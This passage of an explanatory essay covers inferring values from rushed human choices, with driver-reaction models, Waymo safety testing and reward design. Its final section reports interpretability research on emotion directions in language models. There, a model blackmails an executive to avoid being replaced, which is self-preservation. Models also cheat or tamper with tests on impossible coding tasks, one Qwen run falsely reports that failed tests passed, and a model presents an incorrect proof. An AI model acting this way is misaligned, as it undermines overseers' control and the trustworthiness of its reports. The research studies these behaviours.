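If the driver thought only of carrying on or braking, the braking raises the probability that the driver cares from 50 to 79 percent. If the program wrongly includes steering among the options the driver considered, the probability drops to 6 percent, because a caring driver who had thought of steering would almost certainly have steered. If the program also leaves out carrying on, braking becomes the worst option for a caring driver, and the probability drops to 2 percent.

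Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A robot watched a simulated person cross grids that contained lava, inferred a reward function, and then planned its own route. The researchers measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. When the robot knew all the real options but wrongly assumed there was a better one, it lost an average of 0.228. When it also missed some of the real options, it lost an average of 2.059. The median loss was zero in both cases, so a few very large losses account for much of the second figure. In the largest, the robot saw the person choose what it assumed was the worst available option, and inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

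They suggest that designers should err toward assuming a larger set of options. For the driver, this would mean putting "carry on" back on the list. That raises the probability from 2 to 6 percent, but the program is still badly wrong until it takes steering off the list.

This matters for real recordings, since at least 149 of the drivers in Sarkar and colleagues' data stayed in their lane and only braked, even though they had an escape path. A program that assumes they all considered changing lanes will infer that they disliked changing lanes. Eye tracking could help, because a driver who never looked to the side probably hadn't considered steering that way.

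### Inferring how much thinking there was time for

A program can estimate how far a driver's thinking got instead of listing what the driver considered. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that in the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends on how good the options are but not on how hard they are to find. They describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. The Boltzmann model can't explain why this person goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find but not longer.

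Their model gives each person a computing budget, which is the number of steps of search before the person acts:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k p(k)\,\pi_k(a \mid s;\, R)$$

Here p(k) is the probability that the person has a budget of k steps, and π_k gives the actions of someone with reward function R who stops searching after k steps. The program estimates the budgets and the reward function together. This is computationally practical when the search improves its answer step by step, because computing the answer after 20 steps also produces the answers after steps 1 to 19.

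Jacob and colleagues tested the model on simulated travelers in mazes with five exits, whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20 steps. It correctly predicted 44 percent of their moves, compared with 20 percent for the Boltzmann model, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The test favored the model because the travelers searched in the way it assumed. On human data from a color-naming game and from chess, it did as well as the Boltzmann model or better, and the budgets it inferred were related to players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

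Video can show when the child came into view, which limits how much planning the driver could have done. Two drivers with the same values could act differently if one had half a second and the other had three. The effect can be large. In a simulation by Schumann and colleagues, the driver crashed much less often when it could consider more plans. To infer a driver's values, however, a program needs a model of how the driver searches for a plan, and nobody knows in detail how frightened drivers do this.

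### Reading strength from speed

Response times can separate β from reward. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options, resembles the accumulation models of braking. Noisy evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate v, the difference in value between the two. The person chooses when the total reaches b in one direction or the other, so b measures how cautious the person is. The probability of choosing the better option and the average time to choose are

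$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2b, and it again contains only the product of b and v. The second lets a program work out b and v separately.

| | Value gap v | Caution b | Chooses the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Less cautious | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
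| Weaker preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |

Lower caution and a weaker preference have the same effect on choices, but lower caution makes people decide faster and a weaker preference makes them decide slower. Participants in Critcher and colleagues' experiments took a quick decision as a sign of certainty, so they were in effect assuming that Justin and Nate were equally cautious.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous people. Choices alone can give the wrong average when people's preferences differ. Suppose six people in ten prefer option A by 3 points, four in ten prefer B by 10 points, and β is 1. On average B is better by 2.2 points, but A gets 57 percent of the choices, because a person's chance of choosing B can't exceed 100 percent, however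 strongly they prefer it. People with a stronger preference do choose faster, and the method uses this difference in speed to estimate the average. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if the drift-diffusion model is right and everyone is equally cautious, their estimate approaches the true average even with a single choice from each person.

The researchers tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. On a measure of similarity where 1 is perfect, it reached about 0.998, while a method that used only choices leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and the researchers had to estimate the "true" preferences from each person's choices.

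Related work has grown quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times in a model that reduces to the usual choice model if one ignores the times. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong preferences are, and argues that this helps a program generalize better than learning only which option people prefer. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes. If the Osnabrück researchers kept the key-press times, they could check whether haste lowered people's caution or weakened their preferences. They would have times only for trials in which people changed lanes, though, because staying in lane required no key press.

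Real emergencies are a harder case. Eyes and muscles take up a large part of a half-second response, and the model has to subtract that time before it can infer preferences from the rest. A quick response may also reflect urgency rather than how much the obstacle matters. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution can vary between people and over time, and it probably varies a great deal among drivers with half a second to three seconds left.

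### Adding calm choices by the same person

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if the program also had data on how the same person chooses with plenty of time. If the person's values are the same in both conditions, the calm choices can set the scale. For the driver who avoids potholes and spares children, we can set β to 1 for ordinary driving. If comparing paired calm and rushed choices then shows that β falls to 0.2 in emergencies, the gap for the child becomes 2.0/0.2 = 10, more than three times the gap of 2.9 for the pothole.

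Calm choices can also reveal mistakes that favor one direction. A driver who spares pedestrians on either side when there is time, but in a hurry spares only those on the left, is probably veering right under pressure. And if a driver calmly picks the free lane whenever someone points it out, but brakes without changing lanes in an emergency, the driver more likely overlooked the free lane than disliked steering. Drivers can make these calm choices before anything has gone wrong, whereas they can be asked whether they endorse what they did only afterward.

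A questionnaire might be enough to collect such choices, because people's choices in text closely matched those in virtual reality in the later experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues.

But calm answers don't necessarily show what people really value. Some people in Faulhaber and colleagues' simulator drove off a virtual cliff to save others, at no risk to themselves. If the same people swerved away from a real cliff, fear might have overridden their values, or the earlier choice might have been easy only because nothing was at stake. A program couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and would need a further assumption about when people show what they really want.

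Each Osnabrück participant made nine choices at each speed. That was too few to fit 18 values for one person, so the researchers pooled everyone's data. Measuring one person's errors would require fewer kinds of obstacle and many more repetitions. It takes roughly 110 choices at each speed to distinguish a driver who picks the better option 88 percent of the time from one who picks it 73 percent of the time. A simulator could provide that many, but most drivers will never have more than a few real emergencies on record.

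## What developers of self-driving cars use besides human emergency reactions

Developers of self-driving cars can train and test their cars without waiting for each driver to have more emergencies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published detailed accounts of several methods for doing this. Its safety tests use recorded human reactions as a standard for the car to match or beat, not as examples to copy.

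### An attentive driver as the standard

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo runs each conflict once with its own driving software and once with a model of a driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The modeled driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, a standard that no real driver meets all the time.

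The model's timing comes from real emergencies. Waymo's researchers took 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 and removed those in which the driver looked away, was drowsy or never responded, along with a few they couldn't use. In the remaining 36, they marked when the first surprising sign of trouble appeared and when the danger had become clear. If U is the number of seconds between those two moments, the straight line that best fits the drivers' response times T is

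$$T = 0.63 + 0.47\,U$$

The model responds after 1.1 seconds if the danger takes a second to become clear, and after 0.63 seconds if it is clear at once, as when a child runs out from between parked cars. All 36 events involved a vehicle ahead, though, so the figure for the child is an extrapolation.

The model chooses its maneuver less like a human does. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver has to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out.

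Waymo also makes the model respond faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, which makes it harder to beat. Kusano and colleagues say this is partly because such crashes can be severe. The extra protection therefore comes from a decision that Waymo's safety staff had plenty of time to make, rather than from what drivers did in the recordings.

Waymo scores each simulation by whether a collision occurred and whether it was likely to cause serious injury. A collision between vehicles counts as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5 percent. The threshold is 10 percent for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5 percent for children on foot. The lower threshold for children compensates for injury estimates that ignore a pedestrian's age, so it doesn't mean that Waymo values children more.

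To pass, the software has to do at least as well as the model on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. It passed a test of more than 13,000 scenarios before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen on the road, so the result can't be converted into a crash rate.

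Waymo considers more than collision counts. In one group of scenarios, the previous version of its software braked lightly and passed close by pedestrians, while a new version braked earlier and harder. The new version had more simulated collisions, but Waymo accepted it because it still met the standard and drove more cautiously.

Two studies put Waymo's software into reconstructions of real fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) found that when the software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash without an urgent maneuver. When it replaced the other driver, it prevented an estimated 82 percent of crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with the attentive-driver model in 16 conflicts.

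| | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 | 93% |
| Attentive-driver model | 10 of 16 | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is too small to show much. Kusano and colleagues also cited the 84 percent figure in 2022, so it probably doesn't come from a test of Waymo's 2026 software. The model's own result may be more informative, because it prevented 10 crashes that had killed someone with roughly human response times. Paying attention and choosing the right maneuver evidently matter a great deal, even without faster reflexes.

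### The speed before the child appears

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, based on Waymo's model. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

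This comparison covers what happened after the child appeared. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened near an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a human driver takes 0.63 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 17 mph, the car travels 4.8 m before braking and another 1.3 m while slowing to 14 mph. A child hit at 14 mph must therefore have appeared about 6.1 m ahead. If the same driver had been going 10 mph, the car would have stopped within 4.2 m, before reaching the child.

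Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new reference driver, ReD, which it says can also represent precautions like slowing down early. ReD is based on the simulated driver that Schumann and colleagues developed. ReD chooses its own maneuver while still uncertain about what others will do, so it doesn't benefit from hindsight. But the three scenarios in the published tests all begin with another vehicle's dangerous move, so they provide little evidence about how well ReD represents precautions.

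A more realistic human standard can also be easier to beat. The simulated driver usually crashed when an oncoming car drove straight at it, so if Waymo used the same settings for its standard, a self-driving car could crash in half of those runs and still do better. The simulated driver's crash rate depends on how many plans it can consider, so whoever chooses that number partly decides how safe the self-driving car has to be.

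### Adding a penalty for crashes

To train a car, developers can tell the program directly that crashes are bad. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and learns which ones lead to higher reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with behavior cloning by training a policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

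The first term is the policy's expected total reward in simulation, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the usual cloning objective, weighted by λ. In ordinary traffic, the policy learns from both terms. When it drifts into situations the recordings don't cover, it learns mainly from the reward.

The reward function is simple. The policy loses points if it comes within a meter of another vehicle, up to 1 point on contact. It also loses points if it comes within a meter of the road's edge, up to 2 points if it is a meter or more off the road.

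Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss, and all the policies in the table trained on the tenth with the highest estimates. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driving |
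|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, cloning plus reward failed 38 percent less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all segments, it did slightly worse than that method and covered less distance. The reward helped most in rare, dangerous situations, where human examples are scarce and least reliable.

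This reward reflects the judgment of engineers who had time to think, but it leaves out much of what they presumably care about. The car loses 1 point for each moment of contact with another vehicle, whether it scrapes a mirror or hits someone head-on. It loses more, 2 points, for each moment it spends a meter onto an empty grass verge. Lu and colleagues rely on imitation for the rest of good driving, but imitation works better in ordinary traffic than in an emergency.

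### Rating paths that nobody drove

Developers can also ask people to judge what a car should have done. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes a Waymo data set of 4,021 20-second segments showing situations such as a scooter falling into the road. Waymo estimates that such situations make up less than 0.03 percent of driving. Developers usually score a program by how far its planned path is from the recorded one. That treats the recorded path as the only right answer, although a driver could often have braked or steered instead.

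For each segment, raters first find the earliest moment when the problem is visible. A program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three paths, including at least one good response, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract 2 points for a safety problem, a late reaction or a traffic violation, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving. They can subtract more if a path has several faults.

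A program's planned path then gets the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At normal road speeds, "close enough" means within 1 m to the side and 4 m along the road after three seconds. Beyond that, the score falls quickly. If the program is x times the allowed distance from a path rated s, it gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(x-1,\,0)}$$

For example, a path 1.2 m to the side of one rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The program keeps the highest score from the three paths. Xu and colleagues average the results at three and five seconds and raise any score below 4 to 4.

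Poutine, the best-scoring entry that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, a similar program, used closeness to the recorded path as its reward and reached 7.56. Their training data also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

Raters aren't frightened, and they can replay the scene as they judge it. But the replay also shows what happened next. If a cyclist wobbles at the edge of the road and then recovers, a rater who has seen the recovery may think a path that passes close to the cyclist is efficient, although it was reckless given what anyone could have known at the time. Hiding everything after the critical moment would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to check a path for collisions.

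The score is also a poor measure of harm. Under the written rules, raters deduct 2 points for a collision, the same as for a traffic violation, unless they find further faults. No score can fall below 4, so a path that hits a child can get the same score as a harmless path that resembles none of the three rated paths. Training a program on this score does little to make it treat hitting the child as worse.

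### When a test driver takes over

During road tests, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes control if something seems wrong. Developers could have the program copy what the driver does next, as the HG-DAgger method does, but a last-moment correction is itself an emergency reaction.

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo instead uses takeovers to find new tests. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. Existing tests didn't cover 106 of them, so the team added new scenarios. Of those 106 collisions, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unusual ways.

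When a test driver takes over, developers can simulate what the software would have done. This uses the driver's quick judgment that something was wrong, but lets people with more time decide what the car should do. It also catches false alarms, since the simulation may show that the software would have coped. It can't catch dangers that neither the software nor the test driver noticed.

An early takeover could be a much better example to copy. A driver who takes control several seconds before reaching children playing near the road has time to think, and the recording would show the program how to avoid the emergency.

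### Learning to be careful before anything happens

Developers can deliberately collect examples of such caution. In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) asked 24 people to drive past a parked van or truck in a simulator. In 30 percent of the drives, a pedestrian walked out from behind it. The participants knew this could happen because they had seen it in a practice drive.

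On one-way roads, drivers began to move away from a parked vehicle about 36 to 40 m before they reached it, which is more than three seconds ahead at 40 km/h. With oncoming traffic, they waited until they were 13 to 16 m away. They seem to have weighed the danger of a hidden pedestrian against that of an oncoming car, which drivers rarely have time to do in an emergency.

Parashar and colleagues turned these drives into upper and lower limits on the car's speed and position over the next five seconds. A separate planner then chose a path within the limits. The method also worked for several parked vehicles in a row, but not when they overlapped heavily.

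Even these drivers were not careful enough. All but one hit the hidden pedestrian at least once. The researchers trained only on drives without a crash, but that removes fewer careless drives than one might expect, because in 70 percent of drives there was no pedestrian to hit. Suppose half of all drives are careless and a careless driver always hits the pedestrian if there is one, while a careful driver never does. The share of careless drives among those without a crash is then

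$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

A better filter would replay every drive with an added pedestrian stepping out, and keep only the drives where the car could have stopped or steered clear. This is easy in a simulator, and it would also remove drivers who were merely lucky.

### What human reactions are still good for

A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, so it needs to predict their reactions even if it shouldn't copy them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo predicts these reactions when it simulates what would have happened without a takeover. For instance, to work out whether the car behind would have stopped in time, Waymo uses models of human braking and swerving calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes.

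Developers need different selections from the same recordings to predict what drivers will do and to set a standard for driving. Waymo removed distracted drivers to build its attentive-driver model, but a car about to brake hard needs to allow for the chance that the driver behind is looking at a phone. The models behind the 2020 results gave a single response to each situation, which is simpler but can't represent that chance.

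People can also understand a human standard without knowing how the software works. Readers of KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* could follow the claim that an attentive human would have hit the child at 14 mph. Courts already use a similar standard for human drivers in emergencies. But the public may mistake "an attentive human" for a careful one, who might have approached more slowly.

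Finally, some human reactions are skilled. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in the Leeds simulator experiment maneuvered when an oncoming car crossed into their lane. When the car crossed at a steep angle, most people steered toward the lane it had left. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder. Many seem to have braked first and steered once they could see where the gap would be. A program could learn useful maneuvers from these drivers, as long as someone checks which maneuvers worked and whether they endangered anyone else.

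### Fewer injuries, but to whom?

Most of the scores above count harm without recording who suffers it. Suppose two driving programs each cause ten serious injuries in the same simulated conflicts, but the first injures only its own passengers and the second injures only cyclists. The programs are equally safe by a count of serious injuries.

Waymo's 35 groups prevent some of this, because the software can't make up for hitting more cyclists by hitting fewer cars. But the tests don't cover people outside the original conflict. If the car swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian and a motorcyclist then runs into it, the test doesn't count that crash. Kusano and colleagues explain that including such crashes would require estimating how likely other road users are to react in various ways.

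Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their policy and 40 of the imitation method that practiced in simulation. In 15 of the policy's failures, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded path, compared with 6 for the imitation method. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't brake in response, so some of these crashes wouldn't happen on a real road. Still, a car that avoids one collision by moving unexpectedly may pass the risk on to the driver behind.

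Developers could report the estimated injury risk separately for the car's passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and people who weren't involved in the original conflict.

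## Panic and desperation in language models trained on human text

Developers of driving programs can leave frightened drivers out of the training data, but developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, have less control over whose behavior their models copy. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of fiction, conversations, news and forum posts. This is behavior cloning with words as the actions, and some of the text is by or about people under pressure. In post-training, developers teach the model to play the part of a helpful assistant.

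*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) explains how learning to predict human text could affect a model's later behavior as an assistant. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents desperation in some form will predict stories better. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people, including how they behave when desperate.

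### Emergencies written down afterwards

A crash log records a swerve as it happens, without the reasons, while a written account usually comes later, from someone who knows how things turned out. A driver who swerved around a child and into a parked car might write that she never saw the car, or that she would do the same again. A model that learns to predict her account learns both what she did and what she now thinks of it.

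The account may also be wrong about what happened. Someone who had half a second to react to a looming object may later write a paragraph about fear and resolve, because that is how people tell such stories. Novelists have their own reasons to make cornered characters do something drastic. Some text comes from emergencies as they happen, such as messages and transcripts of emergency calls, but it is presumably a tiny share of the total. A language model is therefore unlikely to learn human reflexes and more likely to learn how people say frightened or desperate people behave.

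### Finding a direction for "desperate"

As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that are associated with a particular concept. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

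They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without using the word for it or a direct synonym. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations. If m_e is the average for emotion e, the direction for that emotion is

$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} m_k$$

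The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The topics include an eviction notice and a rejected manuscript but no split-second emergency, so "desperate" and "panicked" here come mostly from slower kinds of trouble.

The directions respond to more than wording. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a test in which a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and only the dose varies. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less. Much like the comparison between a child and a cardboard box, the test changes the stakes and almost nothing else. It shows that something inside the model tracks the stakes, but not whether the model acts on them.

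To find out whether a direction affects behavior, researchers can steer the model, which means adding some of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \hat{v}$$

Here h is the original list of activations, v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and n is the typical length of the activations in that layer. A strength α of 0.05 pushes the activations by 5 percent of their typical length, and a negative α pushes them the other way.

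### Blackmail and impossible code

In the first test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that a new AI system will soon replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased snapshot of the model because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario.

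The second test consists of seven coding tasks with requirements that the model can't meet without cheating. In one, it must write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists all rise in equal steps, so a shortcut formula gives the right totals. The model can admit that it can't meet the requirement, or it can cheat by using the formula. In one run, the model cheated with code that checked only ten entries before assuming that the whole list followed the pattern, so it would give wrong totals for some other lists without warning.

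| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent as "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. As "calm" increased over the same range, cheating fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

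In the list task, the model with more "desperate" cheated without any clear sign of emotion in its text, so someone who read only that transcript would have had no reason to suspect anything like desperation. With less "calm", the model interrupted itself, wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

Only some of this behavior resembles panic, in the sense of making worse choices under threat. Blackmail is wrong, but it might have stopped the replacement. When the researchers reduced "calm" more strongly, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead, which gave up its leverage. Strong "anger" had a similar effect. Unpleasant emotion in general doesn't explain the results, because adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and reducing "nervous" increased it.

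The table also shows that a model's priorities would be hard to infer from what it does under pressure. The same model blackmailed in none of the runs or in nearly three-quarters of them, depending on a small change to its activations.

Steering is artificial, so these rates don't show how much "desperate" matters in ordinary use. Without steering, versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail also tended to produce more "desperate" activity, but a more threatening story could have caused both.

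### The same test in other models

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in three models with public weights. They had the models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave them a direction for "this task is going badly".

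They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering with the tests. In runs where it cheated, the "going badly" signal rose over the ten turns before the cheating and afterwards fell almost to the level of runs on a solvable task. But the signal also reached the level typical of cheating at some point in 73 percent of the runs without cheating.

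On one task, subtracting different directions at the same strength had these effects:

| Direction subtracted from Qwen | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Qwen still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it submitted honest attempts for longer. The push changed Qwen's behavior but not its basic assessment of the problem. The push was about ten times as large as the signal's natural rise before cheating, so natural changes in the signal probably explain only part of the cheating.

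Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have considered this a complete success.

The other two models gave weaker or less consistent results. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent on programming problems with a forbidden shortcut, but adding it did not increase cheating. The signal also failed to distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise or lower the cheating rate on the impossible coding tasks. It had no effect on a business assignment in which the model could copy a competitor's work and the instructions didn't make clear whether that was allowed.

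### Alarm in a game of Pokémon

In 2025, Google described an apparent case of panic in its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that occurred without steering. An independent developer had connected the model to the video game *Pokémon Blue*, in which the player explores a world and battles with a team of creatures. When the team was low on health or on uses of its moves, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and for some stretches it stopped using its route-planning tool entirely. This happened often enough for viewers on the streaming site Twitch to notice.

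The lapse in using the tool is better evidence of panic than the desire to heal an injured team, which is sensible. But the lapse was observed without a controlled comparison. A team is likely to be weak after a long stretch in a difficult dungeon, and such a stretch could cause mistakes by itself.

The model also kept summaries of its earlier play, and errors in them could mislead it for hours. It once spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a remake of the game. Repeated alarm could similarly persist and compound, because a model that has just written several frantic paragraphs has to predict what follows frantic paragraphs. A simple test would be to start many runs from the same saved game, change only the team's health, and count how often the model uses the pathfinder.

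### Copied, trained in or useful

The most direct explanation is that models copy human reactions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions respond in broadly similar ways before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. The same directions also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, as one would expect if the model had learned them by predicting stories. This is good evidence that the patterns come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that text about desperate people caused the cheating, because none of these studies removed such text and trained the model again.

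If copying is the cause, the model has learned a response without the circumstances that gave it a purpose. Unlike a person facing eviction, who has a home to lose, a model that fails a coding test can report that the test is impossible.

Post-training changes how readily the patterns appear. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made the "brooding" and "gloomy" patterns more active and the "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" patterns less active. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found larger differences between companies' models. They gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, and rejected every answer. After eight turns, more than 70 percent of runs with Google's Gemma-3-27B contained highly frustrated language, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

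The pretrained versions of Gemma and two other models, Qwen and OLMo, were much more alike than the post-trained versions. When pretrained Gemma continued an answer that began calmly, it became highly frustrated 2 percent of the time. Post-training raised this to 6 percent, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never became highly frustrated. Training on human text may thus make a breakdown possible, but post-training strongly affects whether one happens. Post-training could affect cheating too. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if a model is rewarded for cheating when a task goes badly, further training could strengthen the link between the two.

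The third explanation is that these directions summarize the model's situation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the "desperate" direction may partly represent something like "an agent that is running out of options". People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from emotional stories would pick up both the situation and the emotion.

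Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's published tests of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. While that model was trying to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" direction rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris takes this to mean that the directions track whether the model has a way forward. A person can also be pleased with a wrong proof, so this episode doesn't settle the matter. But in other tests of the same model, positive emotions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. This is a problem for anyone hoping to make models safe just by reducing their distress.

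The results from Qwen support a mixture of explanations. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their direction into a part that overlaps with 53 emotions and a part that doesn't. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating from 97 to 33 percent, and subtracting the rest reduced it to 70 percent. This somewhat favors an emotional explanation, although directions taken from emotional stories can still carry information about situations. Under strong steering, Qwen also failed to recognize failed tests, which suggests that the signal has a useful function too.

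A single strong reading on an emotion direction is weak evidence that a model is in trouble. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that 51.5 percent of its emotion directions responded most strongly to pieces of text with no conceptual content, often bare numerals. The figure for random directions was 66 percent, so the emotion directions do carry real information.

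None of these results shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say so, and use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior modeled on those of emotional people. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this term is too strong. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, whereas each step of a language model's computation has the same fixed structure. They think Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of what emotion words mean.

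Their objection also distinguishes these models from drivers. In one blackmail run, Alex had seven minutes left, but the deadline was part of the story and didn't limit how long the model could reason. Unlike a driver with half a second to react, the model wrote out its options at length and then chose blackmail.

### Training for composure

To make Gemma calmer, Soligo and colleagues first fine-tuned it to imitate 650 calm responses, but its responses stayed as frustrated as before. They then used preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response over another, on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, and the improvement extended to other kinds of questions. Scores on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't drop.

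The difference may have arisen because the pairs showed the model what to avoid as well as what to do. The two methods also used different data and training settings, so the experiment can't confirm this. The calmer model still had trouble recovering from frustration. When it had to continue an extremely frustrated response, 38 percent of its continuations were highly frustrated too.

This shows that examples of composure can change how a model writes under pressure. Soligo and colleagues also found fewer signs of negative emotion in the model's activations, but they didn't test whether the model became less likely to cheat or blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding more examples of resilience to the pretraining text, though they haven't tested this.

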